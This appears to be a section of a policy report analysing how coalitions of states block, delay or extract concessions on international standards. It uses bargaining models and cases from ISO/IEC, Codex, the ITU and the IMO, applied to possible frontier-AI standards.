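In this scheme, when small states oppose an agreement between the great powers, the great powers adopt it in a club instead of the universal body. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force to set rules against money laundering, then pressed other countries to follow those rules. The tuna case showed that a club's standard has a weaker position in trade law, so the great powers might accept a few amendments to an AI standard to get it through the universal body, but probably not many.

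Smaller states have a better chance when the great powers disagree, because each power then wants adherents and may offer concessions to get them. A coalition can gain more by supporting whichever power offers more than by voting down both drafts. But if the other states are too divided to back either power, the result is a text like Article 19, the international guarantee of free expression, which Drezner counted as a sham, according to the review. An AI standard could also be a sham if it listed broad safety principles but left out the test methods and pass marks.

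The typology assumes that a government's power comes from the size of its market. China has since become a third very large market, so a harmonised standard now needs agreement among three governments with quite different preferences. A large market also doesn't necessarily have many frontier AI developers. The EU is a great power by market size but hosts few of them. It could restrict what foreign developers sell in Europe, while the governments that host those developers could regulate training directly.

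### Consensus as a waiting contest

Drezner's model predicts who will prevail but not how long it will take. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, treat a standards committee as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give up. (This is the economist Joseph Farrell, not Henry.)

Two sponsors each make a proposal, and each knows only the quality of its own. The contest ends when one concedes. If the winning proposal has quality *q*, its sponsor gets *Wq* and the other side gets *Lq*, with *W* larger than *L*. The paper measures vested interest as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, so *v* = 1 means winning is worth twice as much as losing to a proposal of the same quality.

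At every moment, a sponsor weighs what it would lose by waiting a little longer against the chance that its rival is about to concede. A sponsor with a good proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer. The sponsor of the weaker proposal gives in first, and the better proposal wins. Requiring both sides to agree screens out bad proposals, but it does so by delaying the standard.

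The delay can be long. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the solution reduces to a simple formula, in which *q* is the quality of the weaker proposal and *r* is the yearly rate at which the sponsors discount the future:

*t* = −(*v*/*r*) × ln(1 − *q*²)

With *v* = 1, *r* = 10% and *q* = 0.6, the contest lasts about four and a half years and destroys 36% of the standard's value to the two sides. Halving vested interest cuts the wait to just over two years and the loss to 20%. Waits are longest when both proposals are good, which is also when the choice between them matters least to everyone else. In Simcoe's data on internet standards, greater vested interest is also associated with slower decisions.

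In the model, a fast-moving field like AI does not suffer more from this. If the discount rate rises to 50%, the same contest still destroys 36% of the value, but it ends in about 11 months because the sponsors lose more by waiting and so concede sooner.

A neutral party can reduce the loss by letting the contest run for a while and then choosing at random. In the example with *v* = 1 and *r* = 10%, the best time to step in is after about 14 months. By then the sponsors of very weak proposals have given up, and the delay from further screening outweighs its benefit. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that neutral members with a pivotal vote could do this under a supermajority rule. A lower threshold makes that easier but sacrifices some screening. ISO's rules come closest to the pure waiting contest when each camp holds more than a quarter of the votes and can block the other's draft.

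One objection to a deadline after which everyone gets nothing is that the players could simply start again. The same objection applies to ISO's new rule, which cancels overdue projects, if members can propose the same work the next month.

Some anecdotal evidence supports the screening. Kerry reports that, according to participants, Chinese attempts to game the process have had little success because it mostly weeded out weak proposals. But in the model, willingness to wait depends only on quality, and Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that other things matter. Large firms, for instance, may need a standard less than small firms do and so be able to wait longer.

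Frontier AI also does not fit the model's other assumptions well. The model rules out compromise and side payments, but governments can compromise on a definition or offer a trade concession in return for a vote, which should shorten the delay. The model also assumes that both sides prefer either proposal to having no standard. A government that would rather have no standard will never concede, however good the other side's proposal is, so the contest blocks good proposals as well as bad ones.

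### Twelve states against two

A government's options outside the committee therefore matter as much as its votes inside. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, list three alternatives to a negotiated standard: users can converge on a product by themselves, everyone can follow a dominant firm, or firms can build converters and support several standards at once. *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, a chapter on the European monetary regime, argues that the parties least unhappy without an agreement have more influence in negotiating one.

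Suppose two states host all the frontier developers and want SC 42 to adopt their evaluation standard. Twelve other states oppose the draft, and their votes can block it if no more than 47 votes count. The draft is worth 100 to the two states and 20 to the twelve. If it fails, the twelve get 10, which is 10 less than if it passes. The twelve offer to let the draft through in return for changes, and each point of change moves one point of value from the two states to the twelve.

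If the two sides split the gains from agreement equally, as in the standard Nash bargaining solution, the two states concede half the difference between what they would lose if negotiations failed and what the twelve would lose. If the two states would lose no more than the twelve, they concede nothing.

| What happens if the draft fails | Two states' loss elsewhere | Their loss of sales to the twelve | Total loss | Concession |
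|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers trust no other standards body | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| The two publish a club standard, and some buyers resist it | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| The two publish a standard that all other buyers accept | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The same, but the twelve are a larger market | 0 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| The same, but the twelve are a very large market | 0 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

When the two states have no alternative to an agreement, even a coalition with a small market gains a lot in the negotiations. If the two states can publish their own standard and other buyers will accept it, the same coalition gains nothing, even though it still has twelve votes. It would regain influence if its market were larger, because the two states would then risk losing sales that their own standard couldn't replace.

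The two states can also reduce the concession by increasing the coalition's loss if talks fail. If they could credibly threaten to withhold their best models, raising the twelve states' loss from 10 to 30, the coalition would win no concession even with a market worth 30.

The market figures hold only if the coalition would actually stop buying. Buyers have little choice when a phone can't connect to the local network, but to enforce a safety rule, the twelve states would have to keep out models that work and that their own firms want. If only a fifth of a market worth 50 is at risk, the loss of sales is 10 and the concession falls from 20 to zero. A coalition that wants to use its market as leverage would probably need laws that make its preferred standard a condition of sale.

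A coalition with no votes to spare is also fragile. If a concession of 20 is shared equally, each of the twelve members gets less than 2. The two states could offer one member 3 to switch sides, leaving the coalition with 11 votes out of 47, too few to block. Standards bodies discourage such payments between firms, but governments can bargain with aid, trade and access to computing power. A coalition of 15 would be much harder to break up, since the two states would have to win over four members instead of one.

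None of this helps a coalition if the two states don't want the standard. Suppose the standard is a duty to report training compute, which would leave the two states 5 points worse off than no standard. They would prefer it to fail, so a threat to block it gives the coalition no leverage. The states that want compute reporting would have to assemble a majority and then give the two states a reason to comply, and a veto helps with neither. Blocking power is therefore more useful for amending standards that the leading AI states want than for obtaining standards they would rather avoid.

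The calculation also treats the two states as one player. If they are rivals with competing drafts, each may want the support of the twelve, and the coalition could win concessions even if its market is small.

James Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, criticises simple games of this sort for assuming that negotiators know the payoffs and for leaving out their need to learn. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, where a government may not know whether it will have a leading developer in five years or which tests will still be informative. Uncertainty could make agreement easier, since a state that can't tell which text favours it has less reason to fight over the wording. But it could also lead governments to wait until they know more, in which case a coalition that wants delay would need fewer committed members.

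## Contested ballots in ISO/IEC and in food standards

Disputes over document formats, wireless security, encryption and meat show what coalitions have won in ballots and what the losers did next. The first three were in JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, so they followed much the same rules as an AI standard would. The meat disputes were in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN food-standards body from the sardines case. Governments vote there directly, and a simple majority of the votes cast decides when consensus fails.

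### Microsoft's document format

OOXML is the file format in which Microsoft Office saves documents. In 2007 it went to ISO and IEC members as draft standard 29500, under a fast-track procedure that sends a text written elsewhere straight to a ballot. The year before, ISO and IEC had approved a competing format, OpenDocument, whose supporters included IBM and Sun, two of Microsoft's rivals.

Activists did much of the public campaigning. EDRi, a European digital-rights group, reports in *OOXML* that opponents gathered around the website noooxml.org, collected more than 45,000 signatures and put their objections to the national bodies. Only those bodies could vote, so the campaign had to persuade them country by country.

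The ballot closed on 2 September 2007, and the draft failed both tests. It got 53% of the P-members' votes, short of the required two-thirds, according to an ISO statement reproduced in Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500*. Negative votes made up 26% of the total, just over the limit of a quarter. Only 41 of the 104 countries that could vote were P-members, and the others were much more favourable to the draft, so their support nearly kept the negative votes within the limit. When so many countries outside the committee can vote, a blocking coalition needs most of its members to be on the committee.

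After the defeat, a special meeting went through the 3,500 comments members had sent in, and the national bodies then had 30 days to reconsider their votes. ISO (2008) reported that when that period ended on 29 March 2008, the draft had 75% of the P-members' votes and only 14% of all votes were negative. The percentages don't show how many countries changed their vote because the text had improved and how many gave in to lobbying. The national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and IEC dismissed the appeals.

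The opponents had won a delay of almost seven months and some changes to the text, but they had little effect on the market. Office 2007 was on sale before the ballot opened and saved files in the new format by default, and Microsoft didn't change this after losing the vote. ISO's approval probably mattered most for sales to governments that wanted documents in an internationally standardised format.

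### China's wireless security standard

WAPI is a Chinese method for controlling who can join a Wi-Fi network and for encrypting the traffic on it. China at first planned to require it domestically, which would have made foreign suppliers work with one of 11 Chinese companies. It postponed the rule after the US State Department objected, according to Ellinger (2006). China also proposed WAPI to JTC 1 as an amendment to the international version of the IEEE's Wi-Fi standard.

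The IEEE had its own security amendment, 802.11i. Meetings in Orlando, Geneva and Beijing in 2004 and 2005 did not produce a combined text, so the two proposals went to parallel ballots. Members had five months to consider ISO's 199-page draft containing WAPI, *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005). When voting ended on 7 March 2006, WAPI had lost by 17 votes to 8 and 802.11i had passed by 24 to 3, according to an ISO statement reported by IT World Canada.

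China's wireless standards group blamed the IEEE and Intel for the defeat, rather than other governments. It accused the IEEE of misleading the national bodies, said it had 49 pieces of evidence, and complained that Intel dominated wireless standard-setting, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. The comments that members attached to their votes suggest a simpler explanation, although firms that already sold 802.11i equipment did have a reason to lobby. Some members objected that WAPI came out of a fairly closed process, that its developers had not disclosed the security algorithms, and that it seemed incompatible with existing equipment, InformationWeek reported. Many also wanted to harmonise the two methods, with 802.11i as the foundation.

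China went ahead with WAPI anyway. The Mail & Guardian, citing the official Xinhua news agency, reported that China would keep promoting the standard and use it domestically. In 2009 Chinese regulators began requiring mobile phones with Wi-Fi to also support WAPI. A rule allowing only WAPI would have been harder to defend at the WTO, because 802.11i was by then the international standard.

A country that loses a ballot can keep its seat and go on raising objections for many years, as China did after losing 17 to 8. In November 2008, SC 6, the networking subcommittee, asked its members to review a paper on China's position, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 6's *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008). More than a decade later, the Chinese national body was still submitting ballot comments on the international Wi-Fi standard, and Stanley (2022) formally replied to them as chair of the IEEE's Wi-Fi group.

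### Two ciphers from the NSA

The US National Security Agency (NSA) is probably the most capable cryptographic organisation in the world, but it could not get two of its ciphers (methods of encrypting data), Simon and Speck, into an ISO/IEC standard. The NSA had designed them for small devices with little computing power. In 2014 the US national body proposed adding them to ISO/IEC 29192-2, a standard for such devices, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper*.

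Only four national bodies answered the first consultation. Russia and the United States were in favour, and Germany and Norway were against. Academic and industry experts from Germany, Japan and Israel later became prominent opponents. They worried that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them, according to iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*. Many cryptographers already believed that it had planted a weakness in an earlier standard, Dual EC, which generates random numbers for encryption.

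The opponents asked for a design rationale, a document in which a cipher's designers explain their choices and list the attacks they have tried against it. The NSA's designers at first declined to provide one. In the first formal ballot, early in 2017, 15 national bodies voted in favour, 8 voted against and 26 abstained. Support was 65% of the votes cast, just under the two-thirds that the committee can accept as consensus when there is doubt, and would have passed that threshold if one opponent had abstained. Many national bodies had no experts who could judge a cipher, and their abstentions gave the eight opponents much more weight.

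The NSA then made concessions at a 2017 meeting in Hamilton, New Zealand, where the Americans handed out a 22-page explanation of the design and agreed to drop the weaker versions, The Fiscal Times reported in a Reuters story. The next ballot went 15 to 7, enough for a two-thirds majority. But the opponents thought the designers had explained too little about how they chose the number of rounds, the repeated scrambling steps that make a cipher hard to break. The designers also refused to say whether they knew of attacks that outside researchers had not found. The working group decided there was still sustained opposition and held a third ballot, which went 14 to 8.

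In April 2018 the working group met in Wuhan. Of the 16 delegations present, 8 voted to cancel the project, 4 wanted another ballot and 4 abstained. The parent subcommittee confirmed the cancellation.

The NSA points out that a solid majority supported the ciphers at all three ballots, and that they fell short only of an "effective 75%". This appears to refer to the rule at the next stage that no more than a quarter of the votes could be negative. Even in the agency's best ballot, 32% of the votes were negative, so the ciphers would have needed new support from outside voters or from countries that had abstained.

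The coalition may have stopped good ciphers. The NSA says that more than 70 papers support its view that they are secure, and that it knows of no technique for exploiting them. In *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2018) doubted that they contained backdoors. The working group said that it was not judging their security, only that there was not enough confidence in them. The NSA's expertise was part of the problem, because the agency might have known about weaknesses that nobody else could find. A leading AI developer that proposed its own safety test could face the same suspicion, especially if it would not say how its models had done on other tests.

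Simon still entered international standards after the cancellation. In October 2018, six months after the Wuhan meeting, ISO (2018) published a standard for using Simon in radio-frequency identification tags, the small chips that track goods. According to ISO (2026), a new edition came out in March 2026 under SC 31, another subcommittee of JTC 1. It includes versions that encrypt data in 64-bit blocks, a size the NSA had given up in the earlier negotiations. The US government could also use the ciphers without any standard, and the NSA has certified one version of each for national security systems.

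### Hormones in meat

Codex sets maximum residue limits, the highest amounts of a veterinary drug that should remain in food. Meat exporters wanted limits for several hormones that make cattle grow faster, since a Codex limit would help them argue that their meat was safe. The European Community banned using these hormones to promote growth. Its members objected in principle to setting limits for a practice they prohibited, though they did not contest the evaluation by Codex's scientific advisers.

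In 1991 the Netherlands, speaking for the Community's members, asked for a vote if the meeting would not postpone the question. The limits failed by 27 votes to 12, with 9 abstentions, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission (1991). When the limits came back in 1995, Spain moved on behalf of the EU to adjourn the debate and lost by 31 votes to 28. The United States asked for a secret ballot, and the limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions, the Commission recorded.

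The 1991 vote and the 1995 adjournment vote were both roll calls, so comparing them shows roughly where the new majority came from. Of the 31 countries that refused to adjourn in 1995, seven had voted for the limits in 1991, eight had abstained, six, including China and Indonesia, had voted against, and ten had not voted. The exporters gained three times as many votes from countries that had abstained or not voted in 1991 as from former opponents. The Europeans also gained Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, which had voted for the limits in 1991 but supported the adjournment in 1995.

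At the same session, the EU did win an adjournment, by 33 votes to 31, on bovine somatotropin (rBST), a hormone that makes dairy cows produce more milk. Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea had refused to delay the other hormones but voted to delay this one. Britain had voted to delay the others but broke with the rest of the EU by refusing to delay rBST. The rBST limits were still waiting for final adoption 20 years later, after what DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) called a "mammoth debate". A two-vote majority was enough to start the delay, and the EU's side could then rely on the commission's reluctance to vote without consensus.

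Losing the vote on the other hormones did not change European policy. In October 1995, a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits were not binding and that the hormone ban, which had applied throughout the Community since 1988, also covered imports (Hansard, 1995).

The exporters had more success at the WTO. According to FAO's *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Cattle Rejected by WTO* (1997), a WTO panel rejected the import ban in its 1997 interim report because the ban did not rest on scientific evidence. The case came under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which is separate from the TBT Agreement. The Codex limits probably strengthened the exporters' case, but the panel also had the scientific evidence to consider. In 2012 the EU still prohibited imports of meat from animals treated with growth promoters.

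### Ractopamine and zilpaterol

Ractopamine is a feed additive that helps pigs grow and keeps them lean. Codex members failed to agree on limits for it in 2010 and again in 2011, when the US Trade Representative complained that political considerations should not influence a food-safety authority. In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote. The EU requested a secret ballot, although the European Community's observer had criticised the use of one in 1995.

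Three votes followed, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). Members agreed to a secret ballot by 92 votes to 41, decided by 68 to 64 to vote on adoption, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67. If one country had switched sides, the last vote would have been a tie. A secret ballot makes it harder to buy votes with aid or trade concessions, because the buyer can't check how a country voted.

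The EU and other European countries, about 45 in all, opposed the limits with the support of China, India, Russia, Turkey, Iran, Egypt and others, according to the European Union's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine*. The Cattle Site's *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Residue Levels for Beef* (2012) reported that the United States, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ghana and the Philippines were among the countries in favor. Since China and India alone had more than a third of the world's population, the limits would almost certainly have failed a population test like the one in CEN.

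The losers did not change their rules to match the new limits. In October 2012 the Council of the European Union (2012) regretted that Codex had adopted them by a margin of only two votes instead of by consensus. It stressed that the EU still strictly prohibited the use of such drugs and imports of meat from treated animals, according to Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012). The exporters gained a possible legal argument, as they had in 1995. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explained that a Codex limit would make it easier to challenge importing countries' bans.

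The most recent major fight was over zilpaterol, another growth promoter for cattle. In 2012, before the scientific work had begun, the EU and others argued that evaluating the drug would waste resources because the EU would block consensus on any limits. Codex put it on the list for evaluation anyway. In 2022 members voted to advance the limits but voted against changing the rules to allow final adoption at that session, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission (2022).

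The chair spent much of the next year consulting about 90 members. At the commission's next meeting, in November 2023, the UK proposed a footnote that might let countries decline to accept the limits. The EU would agree to advance the limits to the final step only if they were then held there, like the limits for rBST. Neither proposal won consensus. The commission voted 86 to 51 to advance the limits and 88 to 49 to adopt them, according to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023). China, Russia, Türkiye and the EU were among the declared opponents. At the commission's 49th session, members adopted more texts on veterinary drug residues, and several members recorded reservations, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman.

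### The same votes under different rules

Codex needed only a simple majority to adopt the zilpaterol limits. In ISO, the same share of negative votes would have defeated a standard. The table shows the share of negative votes in six ballots and the result under each rule, applying only the quarter test for ISO.

| Ballot | Votes against | Actual result | ISO's quarter test | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
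| OOXML, 2007 | 26% | Failed | Fails | Passes |
| WAPI, 2006 | 68% | Failed | Fails | Fails |
| Simon and Speck, third ballot | 36% | Failed | Fails | Passes |
| Cattle hormones, 1995 | 47% | Adopted | Fails | Passes |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | 49% | Adopted | Fails | Passes |
| Zilpaterol, 2023 | 36% | Adopted | Fails | Passes |

The Simon and Speck ciphers failed, although they met almost the same level of opposition as the limits for the drug zilpaterol, which passed. Of the six texts, only WAPI would have failed under both voting rules.

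The table can't show how countries would have behaved under different rules. Meat exporters might have accepted the British footnote if they had needed three-quarters of the vote. The EU might have offered less, because it would have had enough votes for a veto. A voting rule could therefore affect the negotiations before a vote more than it affects the final count.

### Who organised the coalitions

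Governments openly led the coalitions in Codex. Spain and the Netherlands proposed motions on behalf of all the European members, while the United States led the exporters. The Europeans were not always united, as Britain's vote on rBST showed. In 1995, several EU governments also dissociated themselves from a statement by the European Community's observer, who had suggested that the Community might rethink its participation in Codex.

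The ISO and IEC coalitions formed in other ways. Companies and activists campaigned against OOXML, and firms with existing products had the clearest interest in defeating WAPI. Specialists led the resistance to Simon and Speck. Some came from close US allies, but they seem to have acted mainly out of professional distrust, not under a joint plan by their governments.

Governments that wanted to block an AI standard in SC 42 would probably find it hard to copy the tactics the EU used in Codex. They would do better to find a technical objection that experts in many countries already share. The dispute over the ciphers suggests that support for such an objection doesn't have to follow alliances, since Germany and Norway opposed the NSA's proposal while Russia at first supported it. But such a coalition might dissolve once the proposer answered the technical questions, even if some governments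 still had political reasons to object. The NSA might have won if it had supplied a convincing design rationale.

### What the losers did next

The main losers in these votes largely carried on as before. Microsoft kept its format after the 2007 defeat, China used WAPI at home, the NSA took one of its ciphers to another subcommittee, and the EU kept its bans. Each had a good alternative to an agreement. Microsoft had its existing customers, China and the EU had large home markets, and the NSA had the US government as a buyer.

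The votes had more effect on the texts and on other institutions. The first OOXML ballot forced revisions, and the ballots on Simon and Speck led the NSA to remove the weaker versions. Exporters could cite the Codex limits at the WTO.

The contested ballots probably affected smaller countries most. A country with a small market and few scientists may simply adopt a Codex limit, or buy whichever Wi-Fi equipment the rest of the world uses. Such decisions attract little attention, so it is hard to tell how many of them the ballots influenced.

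### How famous fights mislead

Nearly all standards pass without a contest, and Codex's disputes over growth promoters are exceptions. At its 2023 session, Codex adopted 426 limits for pesticide residues and more than 400 provisions on food additives. The USDA reports that the limits for the growth promoter zilpaterol were the only item the commission did not settle by consensus.

Codex members voted on hormones in 1991 and several times in 1995, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's reports. In a less well-known case, they adopted a set of guidelines by 46 votes to 16 over US objections. Even people close to Codex can undercount its votes. After the ractopamine decision, a US feed-industry association called it only the third vote in Codex's 49-year history, according to All About Feed's *AFIA comments recent ractopamine developments* (2012).

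Famous cases also leave out many occasions when a few members quietly blocked something, which makes open votes seem more common than they are. If a sponsor expects to lose and never submits a proposal, there is no ballot to study. If the EU had kept zilpaterol off the evaluation list in 2012, few people outside Codex would have heard about it. At the same session, the commission dropped its work on a standard for processed cheese, although some countries still wanted one. The United States and others had argued that the product could not be standardised, and the USDA report mentions no vote.

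The famous cases may also make standards look easier for losers to ignore than they are. Disputes tend to become well known when a large country or company loses and refuses to comply, because the argument then continues for years. A small country that loses a vote and changes its law the next year is unlikely to become a case study. For AI, the famous cases are probably a better guide to how the United States, China or the EU would react to defeat than to how most other countries would.

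## Disputes over internet and shipping rules

In the ITU and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), governments vote directly. ITU members split over a telecommunications treaty in 2012, and again from 2019 over a Chinese design for the internet. In the IMO, the United States and several oil producers have so far blocked adoption of a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, although a large majority of the countries voting had approved it.

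### The telecommunications treaty of 2012

The International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) are a treaty on how countries carry one another's international calls and data. In December 2012, ITU members met in Dubai at the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT) to revise the 1988 version, which was written before most people had heard of the internet.

Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the treaty to give governments a larger role in running the internet. They argued that states have a sovereign right to regulate networks in their own territory, and that American companies and institutions had too much control. Many African governments had more practical aims, such as reducing spam and getting better terms from foreign operators. The United States and its allies wanted to keep the internet out of the treaty because they feared that even a mild clause on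 spam would give governments an excuse to inspect messages.

The final text was fairly weak. It called for governments to "endeavour" to make networks secure and limit bulk messages, and it stated that the treaty did not deal with content. A separate, non-binding resolution encouraged the ITU to take part in internet matters.

The ITU's leaders had promised to proceed by consensus, but that process broke down in the last two days. The chair asked for a show of support for the internet resolution and then treated the resolution as adopted, which angered delegations that did not think they were voting. Iran then called a vote on a clause about states' right of access to international telecommunication services. The clause passed, and the United States, Britain and others announced that they would not sign the treaty. According to the DNS Research Federation (DNSRF), this was the first ITU conference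 where a vote exposed major geopolitical splits over the internet. Most delegations signed, but the United States, Japan, India and the EU countries did not.

The majority gained very little by outvoting the holdouts. The new treaty binds only countries that accept it, and the 1988 version still applies between a country that accepted and one that did not. Refusing did the holdouts almost no harm, because internet operators exchange traffic mainly under commercial contracts, which did not depend on either version.

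Some governments still want to reopen the treaty. The ITU reconvened an expert group on it in 2023 (ITU, *Final Report by the Chair of EG-ITRs*, 2026). In January 2026 the group discussed proposals from Belarus, Tajikistan, the Russian telecoms companies MegaFon and Rostelecom, and the RCC regional group. The proposals set out steps towards revising the regulations and holding another WCIT (RCC, 2026). Supporters of revision usually argue that the 1988 text cannot deal with modern networks and that having two versions in force is confusing.

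The Internet Society, a nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet, opposed holding another WCIT in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). It argued that the conference could revive the 2012 split and lead to treaty rules on matters that governments handle better together with engineers, companies and civil society. In November 2026, 179 member states met in Doha to settle the ITU's programme. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) lists AI standards, submarine cables and child safety among the agreed priorities, but no new treaty conference.

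### New IP

The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules for addressing data and passing it between networks. In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese telecoms operators and China's industry ministry presented the ITU's standardization advisory group with a plan for a successor called New IP. They argued that the existing protocol could not guarantee delivery times for uses such as holographic calls and remote surgery. New IP would have offered such guarantees, variable-length addresses, security features inside the network, and better links between different kinds of network, such as satellites and factory systems. Its sponsors wanted ITU study groups to develop it over several years.

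The strongest technical objection came from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open group of engineers that maintains the Internet Protocol (IP). In March 2020 it replied that it saw no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet these needs, and that a parallel effort would duplicate work and make networks less compatible. European governments and the United States also resisted the plan. Critics worried that security features inside the network would make it easier for a government to identify people or cut them off. Huawei said the design was purely technical and had no such controls built in.

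The dispute was also about who should write internet standards. The Internet Society still opposes network designs that could give the ITU centralised control over routing and addressing. It prefers the IETF because anyone can take part without paying and adoption of its standards is voluntary. This openness is less attractive to a government that wants ministries to have more say, since engineers from large technology companies do much of the IETF's work.

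Study groups normally agree by consensus on what to work on, so sustained objections to the proposed study topics were enough to keep New IP off the work programme. Blocking a proposal at this stage takes much less effort than fighting a mature draft Recommendation.

A sponsor can rename a rejected idea and try again. Parts of New IP came back as "future vertical communication networks", and Huawei promoted other features as "IPv6+", a set of extensions to the current protocol. Opponents then had to recognise the old ideas and object in each group that received them. DNSRF saw a similar risk in the ITU's 2024 decision to continue work on the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), because some people already cite the metaverse as a reason to change networking and routing.

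Members can also give a sponsor less than it asked for. At the ITU's 2024 standardization assembly, proposals for new resolutions on satellite systems, online media services and encryption that could withstand quantum computers became action items, which carry less weight. This gave the sponsors a partial result while letting their opponents limit the work.

Huawei could build the technology without the ITU's permission, but governments that rely on ITU standards in regulations and purchasing contracts had no ITU Recommendation to cite for it.

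### A price on ships' emissions

The IMO's Net-Zero Framework would limit the greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel and charge ships that exceed the limit. It would be an amendment to Annex VI of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. The Global Maritime Forum's *A guide to the IMO's Net-Zero Framework* says that the annex has 111 parties, which cover about 97% of the world's fleet by tonnage.

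Gabbatiss (2025) reports in *Q&A* that more than 60 countries went into the April 2025 talks wanting a levy on every tonne of emissions. Pacific island states led them and hoped to raise money for poorer countries. China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and others preferred tradable credits. Opponents of the levy said that it would hurt developing countries' exports, raise prices and threaten food supplies. UN Trade and Development assessed the options for the IMO and found that all of them would raise shipping costs. It expected the least economic damage from a fuel standard combined with a levy of $150–300 a tonne, if the money went to the poorest and island countries. Brazil called the results nonsensical.

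The levy's supporters probably had enough votes to win, according to a Swiss commodity traders' association, but the negotiators gave up the levy in the hope of a broader consensus. They settled on a compromise based on a proposal from Singapore. Each ship would have two targets for cutting the emissions intensity of its fuel. A ship that missed the easier target would pay $380 per tonne of excess emissions, or buy credits from cleaner ships. A ship that met the easier target but missed the harder one would pay $100 per tonne. Researchers at University College London expected the payments to raise $11–12 billion a year at first.

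China and Brazil accepted the compromise, but the oil producers did not. Saudi Arabia called for a vote, and the framework passed by 63 to 16. Pacific island states thought it too weak and were among the 25 countries that abstained. The United States had already left the talks. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, called the support "less than impressive" because so many countries had abstained. Formal adoption was due at a special session in October.

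### Threats before the vote

In August 2025, four US cabinet secretaries objected to the framework in the *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* by Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025). They called the framework a carbon tax imposed on Americans by an unaccountable UN body. They said it would benefit China, require expensive fuels that were not available at scale, and exclude fuels in which American industry leads, such as liquefied natural gas (LNG). They also warned other IMO members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate".

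In a second, more specific statement on 10 October, the government said it was considering visa restrictions, among other measures, against countries that supported the framework, as Mcarthur (2025) reported in *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal*. Gabbatiss also mentions threats of tariffs and sanctions. These measures were unrelated to shipping fuel, so countries that wanted the framework now also had to consider their exports and their officials' travel.

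Several other governments objected on economic grounds. Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Sierra Leone, the United Arab Emirates and Venezuela submitted an analysis of how the framework would increase inflation, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

The October vote was a roll call, according to ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session*. Washington could therefore see how each country voted, which had not been possible in the secret Codex ballot on ractopamine.

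### The adjournment

When the special session opened on 14 October, US and Saudi delegates first tried to stall it by challenging the agenda, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. They also proposed replacing the IMO's usual tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, under which the amendment could not have taken effect until enough governments formally accepted it.

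BIMCO considers the proposal to require explicit acceptance crucial to what happened. The draft's fixed dates assumed tacit acceptance, which takes at least 16 months. Explicit acceptance could have taken much longer, so some duties might have been due to start before the amendment was in force. Many states supported the proposal, and a vote on it was near when Saudi Arabia called for an adjournment.

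On 17 October, 57 countries voted to put off the decision for a year, 49 voted against, and 21 abstained. Accounts differ on who proposed the delay. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) calls it Saudi Arabia's motion, while Offshore Energy reports that Singapore put it forward and Saudi Arabia called the vote. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* says the IMO's secretariat suggested it. If Singapore proposed the delay, it may have been trying to save its own compromise from defeat.

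Adopting the framework would have required two-thirds of the votes, but adjourning required only a simple majority. Delay still took more votes than rejection would have, because 36 of the 106 countries that voted could have defeated the framework in a direct vote. But delay was much easier to support. China, India and Kenya, which had voted for the framework in April, could postpone it without opposing it outright. Many countries that had not declared a position also voted for the delay, according to The Maritime Executive.

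Supporters of the framework also had reason to avoid a narrow win, because countries with more than half the world's registered tonnage could have overturned it by objecting in writing.

It is hard to tell how many votes the American threats changed. Greece and Cyprus, which both have large shipping industries, abstained even though the EU supported the framework. Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again* reports that some owners who had invested heavily in LNG-powered ships sided with the framework's opponents. China and India had also preferred a weaker system from the start, so they may have welcomed another chance to negotiate.

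### What followed in 2026

IMO (2025) announced that members would use the year's delay to work towards consensus. But the delay meant that they could not adopt the text unchanged. The first year of monitoring was to begin on 1 January 2028, and the amendment could not enter into force until at least 16 months after a vote. If members voted in October 2026, the earliest possible date was February 2028. They therefore had to change the dates, which gave opponents an opportunity to renegotiate the rest of the text.

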